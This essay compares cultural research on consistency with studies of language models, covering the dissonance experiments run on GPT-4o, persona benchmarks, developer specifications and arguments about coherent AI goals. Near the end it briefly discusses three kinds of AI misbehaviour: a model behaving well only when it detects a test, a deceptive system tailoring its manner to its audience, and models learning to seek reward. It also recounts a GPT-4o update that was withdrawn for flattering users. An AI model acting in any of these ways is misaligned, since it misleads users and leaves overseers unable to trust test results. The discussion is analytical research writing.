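Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem Chen and Risen offered in support is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. That error doesn't make the older experiments reliable, because the students' prints moved apart before the choice.

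Choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of .26 of a standard deviation, compared with .61 in an earlier analysis of conventional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analyzed 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and found an effect of .40, with no sign that unpublished studies with null results had inflated it.

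The phenomenon still holds up, but the cultural difference is less certain. Izuma and Murayama list the experiments by Heine and Lehman, Kitayama and colleagues, and Hoshino-Browne and colleagues among those that researchers should repeat with a better design. They think comparisons between randomly assigned conditions are safer, since the false effect should normally be about the same in each. The rise in the Canadians' spread from 4.3 mm after praise to 15.8 mm after criticism is therefore fairly good evidence that they were justifying their choices. But researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture, and the false effect will differ between countries if people's choices follow their preferences more closely in one than in the other.

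There is evidence that cultures differ in how closely people's choices follow their preferences. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies in which middle-class Indians' choices were less closely tied to their preferences than North Americans' were. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (Uchida, Savani and colleagues, 2017) reports that Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to choose what they liked most. Subtle social cues, such as simple drawings of faces, brought the Japanese participants' choices closer to their preferences but did not affect the Americans' choices.

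That is a serious problem for the experiments with faces, because $\rho$ would then be lower in Japan and rise there when faces are in view. The formula would produce little spread among Japanese participants in the standard procedure, more when they could see faces, and a lot among Americans in both conditions. Kitayama and colleagues found that pattern and attributed it to justification. The same problem could affect the results on choosing for a friend, if Asian Canadians choose a friend's lunch more carefully than their own and so follow their ratings more closely.

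In Heine and Lehman's experiment, the Japanese don't seem to have chosen more randomly than the Canadians, since 59 per cent of the Japanese and 52 per cent of the Canadians chose the CD they had initially preferred. But the two CDs were so close in rank that both figures would probably have been near 50 per cent anyway.

Another way to avoid the problem is to make people believe they are choosing when their preferences can't affect the result, which sets $\rho$ to zero. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, did this at Keio University in Tokyo and found that people came to prefer faces they thought they had chosen. But when twenty people had to choose the face they liked less, their ratings didn't change, which dissonance theory doesn't predict. And because everyone was looking at faces, we can't tell from this experiment whether Japanese people justify choices when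 nothing reminds them of others.

### Arguing against one's own opinion

The other classic test of dissonance is induced compliance. Students write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some of them that they are free to refuse and gives the others no choice. Only the first group has no excuse for having argued for something they don't believe, so they should change their opinion more. (Researchers have since tried a version of this on GPT-4o, a language model.)

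Heine and Lehman's 1997 review of the Asian research found four Japanese studies, and one of Chinese refugees in Hong Kong, that had failed to produce the standard effect, and one Japanese study that had produced it. These results seemed to support a cultural difference, but none of the studies had a Western comparison group, and Heine and Lehman acknowledged that each failure might have been due to a flaw in the procedure.

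A much larger test makes that seem more likely. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, 19 countries and 14 languages. Participants who were free to refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who had no choice. This result held when the researchers allowed for differences between laboratories. If the effect is so hard to find in general, we can learn little about Japan from its absence in a few small Japanese studies.

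People who argued against their own opinion did change it more than people who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance could explain this if people who were told they had no choice felt no less responsible. But they may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of a good argument for higher fees. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to use data from 3,822 of these participants, in 18 countries, to test whether the effects depend on how people see themselves or on how individualist their country is. This should be a better test of culture than the older comparisons, but the effect of choice is so small that it will be hard to find out what strengthens or weakens it.

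Heine and Lehman also mention a contrast observed outside the laboratory. In the 1950s, Festinger and two colleagues joined an American group that expected a great flood, and reported that its members became keener to win converts after the flood failed to come. Two other researchers followed a Japanese sect whose leader had wrongly predicted an earthquake. They saw no such increase, and the leader eventually disbanded the sect. Thomas Kelly (2025) weakens this contrast by arguing from archival records that the American believers soon gave up too.

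### Agreeing because one agreed before

People can also try to be consistent with what they have already done. Salespeople rely on this when they ask for something small first. Someone who has signed a petition, for example, may come to think of herself as a supporter and later give money. If Americans feel more pressure to act as they have in the past, the technique should work better on them.

Cialdini and colleagues (1999) asked students in the United States and Poland whether they would take part in a marketing survey without pay. Some first considered how often they themselves had agreed to such requests, and others considered how often their classmates had. Both kinds of information influenced students in both countries, but their own past behaviour mattered more to the Americans and their classmates' behaviour mattered more to the Poles. Most of this difference was associated with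 how individualist or collectivist each student was, regardless of country.

Poland has no tradition of the Chinese dialectical thought that Peng and Nisbett described, so something else must have made the Polish students care less about their own record. However, the students only said what they would do, and people may misjudge what would influence them.

Petrova, Cialdini and Sills (2007) e-mailed American students and Asian international students at an American university, asking them to complete an online survey. About a month later, they asked for help with a related survey that took twice as long. The Asian students were slightly more likely to complete the first survey. But among the students who had completed it, about 22 per cent of the Americans agreed to the second request, compared with about 10 per cent of the Asian students.

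Differences in keenness can't explain much of the gap between the two groups. Fewer of the Americans had completed the first survey, so those who did may have been a keener group. But if 12 per cent of the Asian students and 10 per cent of the Americans had completed it, and the extra Asian students were all reluctant people who refused the second time, leaving them out would raise the Asian figure for the second survey only from 10 to 12 per cent.

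The practical differences between the groups are harder to dismiss. A long survey is more work in a second language, and students far from home may have less time to spare. The two groups may also have thought differently about the first survey. A student who saw it as a favour could feel a month later that she had done her share, while one who saw it as a sign of what kind of person she is would have a reason to say yes again. That would be a real cultural difference, but it would be as much about what a favour means as about how much people value consistency. It would help to compare students in Japan or China with Americans, each group answering in its own language.

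### Practising what one preaches

People may justify their choices or keep to their habits for private reasons, so other people's disapproval of inconsistency is more direct evidence of a norm. Suh found that Americans, unlike Koreans, rated consistent people more favourably, but few of the raters can have seen any inconsistency. In experiments on hypocrisy, researchers can show people inconsistency directly.

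Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which participants judged someone who had done something wrong, and varied whether that person had preached against it beforehand. Participants generally condemned the wrongdoer more if he had, but the extra condemnation was smaller among Indonesians, Indians and Japanese than among Americans. Comparing the extra condemnation partly controls for differences in how strictly people judge wrongdoing in general. If Japanese participants were more lenient, or avoided the ends of the scale, they would also give milder ratings to the wrongdoer who hadn't preached. But a preference for the middle of the scale could still shrink the difference between the two ratings.

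The researchers also analyzed ratings that employees in 46 countries had given their managers. Employees trusted a manager less if they thought the manager's words and deeds didn't match, but this link was weaker in countries with more interdependent cultures. The survey covers far more countries than the experiments and concerns people the employees knew. However, it is weaker evidence that the mismatch causes distrust, since employees who already distrust a manager will probably notice more broken promises.

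Effron and colleagues attribute the difference to what people think preaching is for. If a manager tells his staff not to drive after drinking and is then caught doing it himself, an American may suspect that he gave the warning to look virtuous. An Indonesian may be more inclined to think he gave it because he cared about his staff, in which case the warning was still kind. One of the experiments gave some support to this explanation.

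Jordan and colleagues (2017) found that Americans dislike hypocrites largely because condemning others falsely suggests that one behaves well oneself. Participants were much more forgiving of people who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it too, although these people's words and deeds were just as inconsistent. So Americans may mainly object to the false claim to virtue rather than the inconsistency itself, and people in more interdependent cultures may be less likely to hear such a claim in moral advice.

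Matching deeds to words also matters in East Asian traditions. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a good person is ashamed when his words go further than his actions. He could hold that view and still speak fluently at court and hardly at all in his village, because adapting his speech to the setting didn't mean breaking his word. Bo's parents might take the same attitude. They may not care how loud he is with his friends, but they would probably object if he lectured his younger brother about helping in the shop and then stayed in bed.

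## Which kind of consistency language models acquire

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to continue text, mostly human writing, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. The human writing comes from many cultures, and it includes many descriptions of sons like Bo and a lot of advice about being true to yourself. The further training adds whatever behavior the developer wants. A model might learn from either source to act the same way everywhere, or to adapt to each situation in a regular way.

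### Answers in English and in Chinese

If some cultures teach consistency as a norm and others don't, models might learn different norms from text in different languages. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested a broader version of this idea. They gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that the versions were a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 and ERNIE 3.5. Each model took every test 100 times in each language, starting afresh each time.

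Some of the tests measured how interdependent an outlook the answers expressed. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated the statement "I respect decisions made by my group". They also chose between pairs of circles whose overlap showed how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues. When tested in Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap.

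The other tests measured styles of thinking. When prompted in Chinese rather than English, the models more often explained what someone did by the situation instead of the person's character. They more often rejected valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they come from plants and everything made of plants is healthy. They also rated it more likely that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults. Adding one sentence to an English prompt, which told the model it was an average person born and living in China, made the English answers resemble the Chinese ones.

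Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards suit people better than models. A standardised effect is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. Among people, the spread reflects how much they differ from one another. A hundred runs of one model differ only because the model generates its words partly at random. Researchers can adjust that randomness, and if they reduce it, even a tiny difference between languages will produce a large standardised effect.

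Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that two models and a handful of questions per test were too few. In October 2025 they reported on eight newer models, four American (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B), using 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. When the models estimated how likely a situation was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1, the language of the prompt changed the average answer by only .005, while a sentence reminding the model that people often grow and change raised it by .165. In the test about explaining behaviour, which used a seven-point scale, Qwen's ratings were .57 points higher in Chinese, GPT-4.1's and ERNIE's were nearly .2 points lower, and the other five models showed no significant difference.

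However, Sun and Wang's prompts may have hidden the effect of language. In their sample prompt, they tell models not to assume anything about a person's cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail. For the test about explaining behaviour, they describe asking models to respond as an "average Chinese person", apparently in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers look Chinese, so they too would have predicted a small difference between languages. Sun and Wang also had to write new items, because Lu and colleagues hadn't released theirs. Sun and Wang's study is good evidence that the effect of language is easy to remove, but weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

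The country where the developer works may also have an influence. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and image generator DALL-E 3 with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0. (Kaiping Peng had studied dialecticism with Nisbett.) They ran eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans typically differ, 100 times for each combination of model and language. The table gives some of the averages.

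| Measure | Higher among people in | American models | Chinese models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | East Asia | 11.5 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | East Asia | 8.7 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Pairing a seagull with the sky, not with a dog | East Asia | 8.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Explaining behaviour by the group | East Asia | 2.81 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
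| Explaining behaviour by the individual | North America | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 | 4.68 |
| Ideally feeling excited | United States | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.12 |

Of the 18 human patterns the study scored, differences by the developer's country matched 7 and contradicted 9, while differences by prompt language matched 8 and contradicted 7. Both results are about what chance would produce. The comparison between countries is also weak because it includes only one developer from each, so any difference could be due to the company rather than the country, and models from two American companies might differ just as much.

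These data also show why the effect sizes mislead. On a question about how often one would ideally feel calm, the models averaged 4.93 out of 5 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. The gap is only a fifth of a point, but because the answers varied so little, it equals .92 of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect among people. In English, ERNIE gave the top score in every run. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the further training in which human ratings teach a model to be a cheerful assistant. They say it produces a "service persona" that hides whatever the model picked up from text. They didn't test the models as they were before that training, so this is a plausible guess.

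None of these tests measures cross-situational consistency. The one about kindergarteners comes closest, since expecting change is part of dialecticism. But people who expect others to change don't necessarily vary across situations themselves. Church's Chinese students scored high on dialecticism, yet described themselves as consistently as Americans did. *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models* (Luo, Du and Qiu, 2024) examined self-concepts more directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated the self-concepts of people from 73 countries, and included more social content for people from collectivist countries. Like Cousins's counts of phrases, this result concerns what a self-description mentions, not whether it stays the same across situations. A direct test would be to have a model describe, in each language, what someone is like with parents, with friends and with professors, and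 then correlate the descriptions.

### Attitude change in GPT-4o

Language models might also have acquired the human habit of adjusting attitudes to fit actions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting the classic essay experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin as a leader on four questions.

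In the first study, of 150 runs, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. The second study had 900 runs. In half the prompts, GPT-4o was told that it was free to choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. In the other half, it was simply told to write an essay. The table shows the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations.

| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
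|---|---|---|
| For Putin | .85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −.10 | .01 |
| Against Putin | −.91 | −1.08 |

The two kinds of essay about Putin left GPT-4o's ratings 1.76 apart when it had no choice and 2.32 apart when it had one. Dissonance theory predicts a wider gap with a choice, but it also predicts little change without one. Three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift may have a simpler cause. A model produces each word from the text so far (its context window), so praise for Putin makes more praise likely. They thought this couldn't explain why choice made a difference. They also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the quality of the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain the effect of choice either.

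In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied that everything a model does depends on its context window, including its response to the words "freely choose", so the context window isn't a rival explanation. They also found that an essay's slant shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote the essay. Dissonance can't explain a shift caused by someone else's essay, because the reader has nothing of her own to justify. In their *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues said that new data invalidated this evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient.

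The finding about authorship explains the basic shift better than it explains the effect of choice. To explain the effect of choice, critics would need to show that the wording about choice has the same effect when someone else wrote the essay. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed in more than choice, since only the free-choice version said that one kind of essay would be more useful.

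It is also unclear which humans GPT-4o resembles. In the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, being free to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in psychology textbooks, and its training text presumably included those textbooks.

Other simulations suggest that training on human text doesn't automatically produce dissonance in language models. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes three classic experiments run with simulated people built on language models, including Brehm's on rating items before and after a choice. The researchers based the simulated people on established theories of attitude change. A minimal version used for comparison showed no attitude change in any condition.

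### One model in different situations

A model has the same weights, the numbers set during training, in every conversation. Those weights can still produce quite different behaviour in different settings, just as a person with the same genes can behave differently at work and at home. Because the weights stay fixed, testing a model again after a month is pointless unless the developer has changed it. Stability over a long conversation, or from one version to the next, is the closer parallel to what English and Chen measured.

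In *PTCBENCH* (February 2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues had models fill in a Big Five questionnaire under neutral conditions and then again while imagining one of twelve situations, such as being at a bar or having lost a job. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120b, Claude Sonnet 4 and two agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini. Under neutral conditions, repeated answers barely differed. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and its neuroticism score (the opposite of emotional stability) rose by 11.6.

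The sizes of these changes are hard to trust. Yu and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 12 points of agreeableness after an imagined divorce, but their table of average changes lists .07 for the model after divorce, hardly above the human figure of .05. They conclude that models often react to life events ten times as strongly as people do, though their table supports this only for Gemini and, after divorce and unemployment, GPT-4o-mini. The prompts also told the models to take the situation into account, so more anxious answers after a job loss may show only that the models followed instructions.

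Another part of the study is easier to compare with research on people. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be high, medium or low on each trait. On extraversion, the "high" version scored 52.5 and the "low" version 20.9. An imagined divorce lowered the first score by 3.3 points and raised the second by .7, so the "high" version still scored far higher. Trait theorists expect much the same of people, who may behave differently at a party and in a queue but still rank in much the same order. The small movements towards the middle may mean little, since a score near the top of a scale has more room to fall than to rise.

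Questionnaires can't show whether such a persona affects what a model does. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents based on a language model the same personality prompts in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone. Agreeable agents reached agreement in 20 per cent of the disputes and 90 per cent of the decisions about art, compared with 0 and 70 per cent for disagreeable agents. The persona therefore made a difference of 20 percentage points in both settings, while the setting made a difference of 70 points for both personas. The effect of extraversion was less consistent. Extraverted agents reached agreement less often than introverted ones in the dispute (10 against 20 per cent) but twice as often in the decision about art (80 against 40 per cent).

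Han and colleagues conclude that the changes were coherent adjustments to each setting and not random. That is probably right for the large differences between settings. But all the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations for each, and with so few the reversal for extraversion could easily be chance. They also didn't repeat the whole experiment to see whether each persona would show the same pattern again. Even systematic change doesn't show that each agent has its own if–then profile, because a setting could calm every agent equally.

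*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest match so far to the research on if–then profiles. The researchers wrote 3,200 scenarios that each offer two sensible ways to act, such as sorting things into fixed categories first or starting with a loose arrangement. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, financial risk, obedience and sincerity. Each pattern appears in four kinds of task: choosing for oneself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task, and carrying out a task. A model's profile for one kind of task is the set of 20 percentages that show how often it chose the organised option, the risky option and so on.

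To check for noise, Liu and colleagues split the scenarios within each kind of task in half and correlated the two resulting profiles. The average correlation was .93. Between different kinds of task, the average was .76, with correlations ranging from .37 to .97. The two kinds of advice were the most alike (.89), while choosing for oneself and carrying out a task were less alike (.63). The standard formula for combining two halves gives a full profile a reliability of .96. Correcting for error, as with English and Chen's figures, therefore raises the .76 only to about .79, so noise explains very little of the difference between kinds of task. Like Bo with his friends and his parents, the models behaved consistently when they chose for themselves and consistently, but somewhat differently, when they carried out tasks.

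The .93 and the .76 may partly reflect what assistants have in common. If nearly all assistants are sincere and avoid health risks, any two of them will have similar profiles, and so will one assistant in two kinds of task. Subtracting the average of all models, as Mischel and Shoda did with the camp average, would show how much of each figure is specific to the individual model. Without that step, the figures show that behavior varies systematically, but not that each model has its own if–then profile. The nine models are also versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which came out in 2024 and are far weaker than today's models, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

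Liu and colleagues also compared the models' behavior in the scenarios with their questionnaire answers about themselves. The two differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The biggest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which was common in the answers but rare in the scenarios. This is another reason to give less weight to the questionnaire results of Yu and colleagues. Japanese and American students' self-descriptions, by contrast, predicted their diaries moderately well.

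Researchers can look inside a language model for the source of a pattern in its behaviour. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that different questions on the same topic activate similar "persona neurons", the parts of a network associated with expressing a personality. This is roughly what Mischel and Shoda's theory would predict, because it traces stable behaviour to features of a situation that set off the same internal responses. But the study used a statistical method that searches for the directions that best separate labelled groups, so it will tend to find clusters. The neurons may also be responding to the vocabulary that questions on the same topic share.

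Liu and colleagues went further by changing the behaviour. They recorded a model's internal activity while it processed reasons for acting one way and reasons for acting the other, and averaged the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it worked made the model more or less likely to choose one option. How organised or cautious a model is can therefore depend partly on what its operators choose to add, which has no obvious parallel in the studies of students.

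### What developers want to stay fixed

Two developers have published their views at length on how consistent a model should be. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting and take on another voice or persona when a company or user legitimately asks for one. It compares Claude to a good actor, whose own values and personality stay the same in every role. A business can give Claude a different name and manner, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

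The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to love a disappointing present. The standard applies only to sincere statements, so a persuasive essay or a villain's lines in a story don't count as lies. By this rule, GPT-4o's essays for and against Putin would not be inconsistent with each other, but it would be a fault if the model's sincere opinion changed depending on which essay it had just written.

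In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits OpenAI sets, and people's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they intend. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style and left more to the model's judgment.

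Both companies let a model's manner vary but want its values to stay the same. Such a model would be more like Bo, who has the same aim with his friends and his parents, than like the student Block considered healthy for describing himself similarly in every relationship. Anthropic also wants the model's underlying personality to stay the same whatever role it plays. Ames and Rosemont, who reject the comparison between people and actors, would probably find that an odd picture of a person.

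OpenAI's emphasis on intent resembles the rule that may explain the Canadian students' behaviour, "if people want me to be quiet, then I am quiet". A model that follows such a rule perfectly will look inconsistent to anyone who compares its conversations, because users want different things. It could also become like the village worthy, who pleases everyone and has no principles of his own. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A model that does this could behave very consistently with each user and still fail by the standards of honesty and care.

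Developers and human communities also differ over which features of a situation should be allowed to change behavior. Few people object if a student speaks more carefully when a professor is watching, but under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. Otherwise, a model could behave well only when it detects a test, and developers could not infer from its passing how it would behave in use.

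These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and a model may fall short. Anthropic gives a reason to think that training in one situation will affect others. If it taught Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might generalise that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. Cialdini's work on people who agree because they agreed before relies on a similar idea, that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. Experiments would have to show whether models generalise in this way. Liu and colleagues' scenarios would suit such an experiment, since they cover sincerity and fairness as well as organisation. If developers get what they want, sincerity and fairness should vary less between kinds of task than organisation does.

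### From consistent people to AI with coherent goals

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very capable system would have coherent goals, meaning that its choices in different situations would serve the same goals. If those goals were bad, the system would pursue them in every situation. One reason for the assumption is that capable humans seem to have coherent goals.

The cultural research weakens the inference from successful people's firm, recognisable characters to the conclusion that capability brings consistency. Japanese students' self-descriptions agree less across roles than American students' do, but nobody has suggested that Japanese students are less capable. Much of the difference may come from modesty, but consistent traits would still be a poor sign of capability, because the American figure would then partly reflect how students fill in questionnaires.

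It doesn't follow that capable AI will have incoherent goals, because varied traits and a single goal are compatible. Suppose that in each situation $s$ a system picks the action that does best by one standard $U$:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(a, s)$$

The best action can be different in every situation even if $U$ never changes, as it is for Bo, whose one aim is to keep the peace. An AI system that is playful with one user and formal with another might also be serving a single goal, good or bad, and a deceptive system would have a particular reason to adapt its manner to its audience. A uniform manner doesn't show that a system has a lasting goal either. ERNIE's answers were completely consistent in earning perfect scores for calm, but those scores are no evidence of what it would pursue.

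The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made another argument for coherence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), one that doesn't depend on the comparison with people. He argued that systems with inconsistent preferences waste resources, so capable ones would tend to remove the inconsistency. Suppose Bo will pay ten cents to swap coffee for tea whenever he is with his parents, and ten cents to swap tea for coffee whenever he is with his friends. Someone who follows him back and forth can collect twenty cents per round trip and leave him with the drink he started with.

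Whether Bo has lost anything depends on why he pays. If he cares only about the taste, he is wasting his money. But if sharing tea pleases his parents and sharing coffee pleases his friends, he gets something for every ten cents, and his preferences are coherent. The philosopher John Broome argued more generally in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that preferences are inconsistent only if the outcomes are the same in every respect that could justify preferring one to another. Cultures seem to differ over which respects could justify a preference. Omohundro's argument doesn't settle which ones do, so we can't use it to predict how alike an AI system's choices would be in two situations that it treats as different.

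Bratman's reasons for consistent plans may be a better guide. They apply equally to an AI agent that works on a program for a week, since it will fail if it keeps changing the program's purpose. But the agent needs this stability only within the task and could adopt a different user's aim for the next one, much as English and Chen's students had one stable self with their parents and another with their friends. Improvement at long tasks is therefore good evidence for coherent goals within tasks, but much weaker evidence for a single goal behind all of them.

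Training could still produce a common goal. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that if developers reward a model in every task for what its human evaluators like, the model may learn to seek the reward itself, which would give it the same aim in all its work. The research on Japanese and Mexican students doesn't count against this, because people don't spend their lives moving between thousands of tasks with the same kind of grader.

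Direct evidence on whether capability brings coherent goals is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single scale of value better. But the outcomes were hypothetical, and Liu and colleagues found large gaps between what models report and what they do. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had some people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others rank them by how coherently they behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are opinions, and they may reflect how many different things an intelligent creature does. An observer who saw Bo at both tables without knowing what he wanted would also rank him low on coherence.
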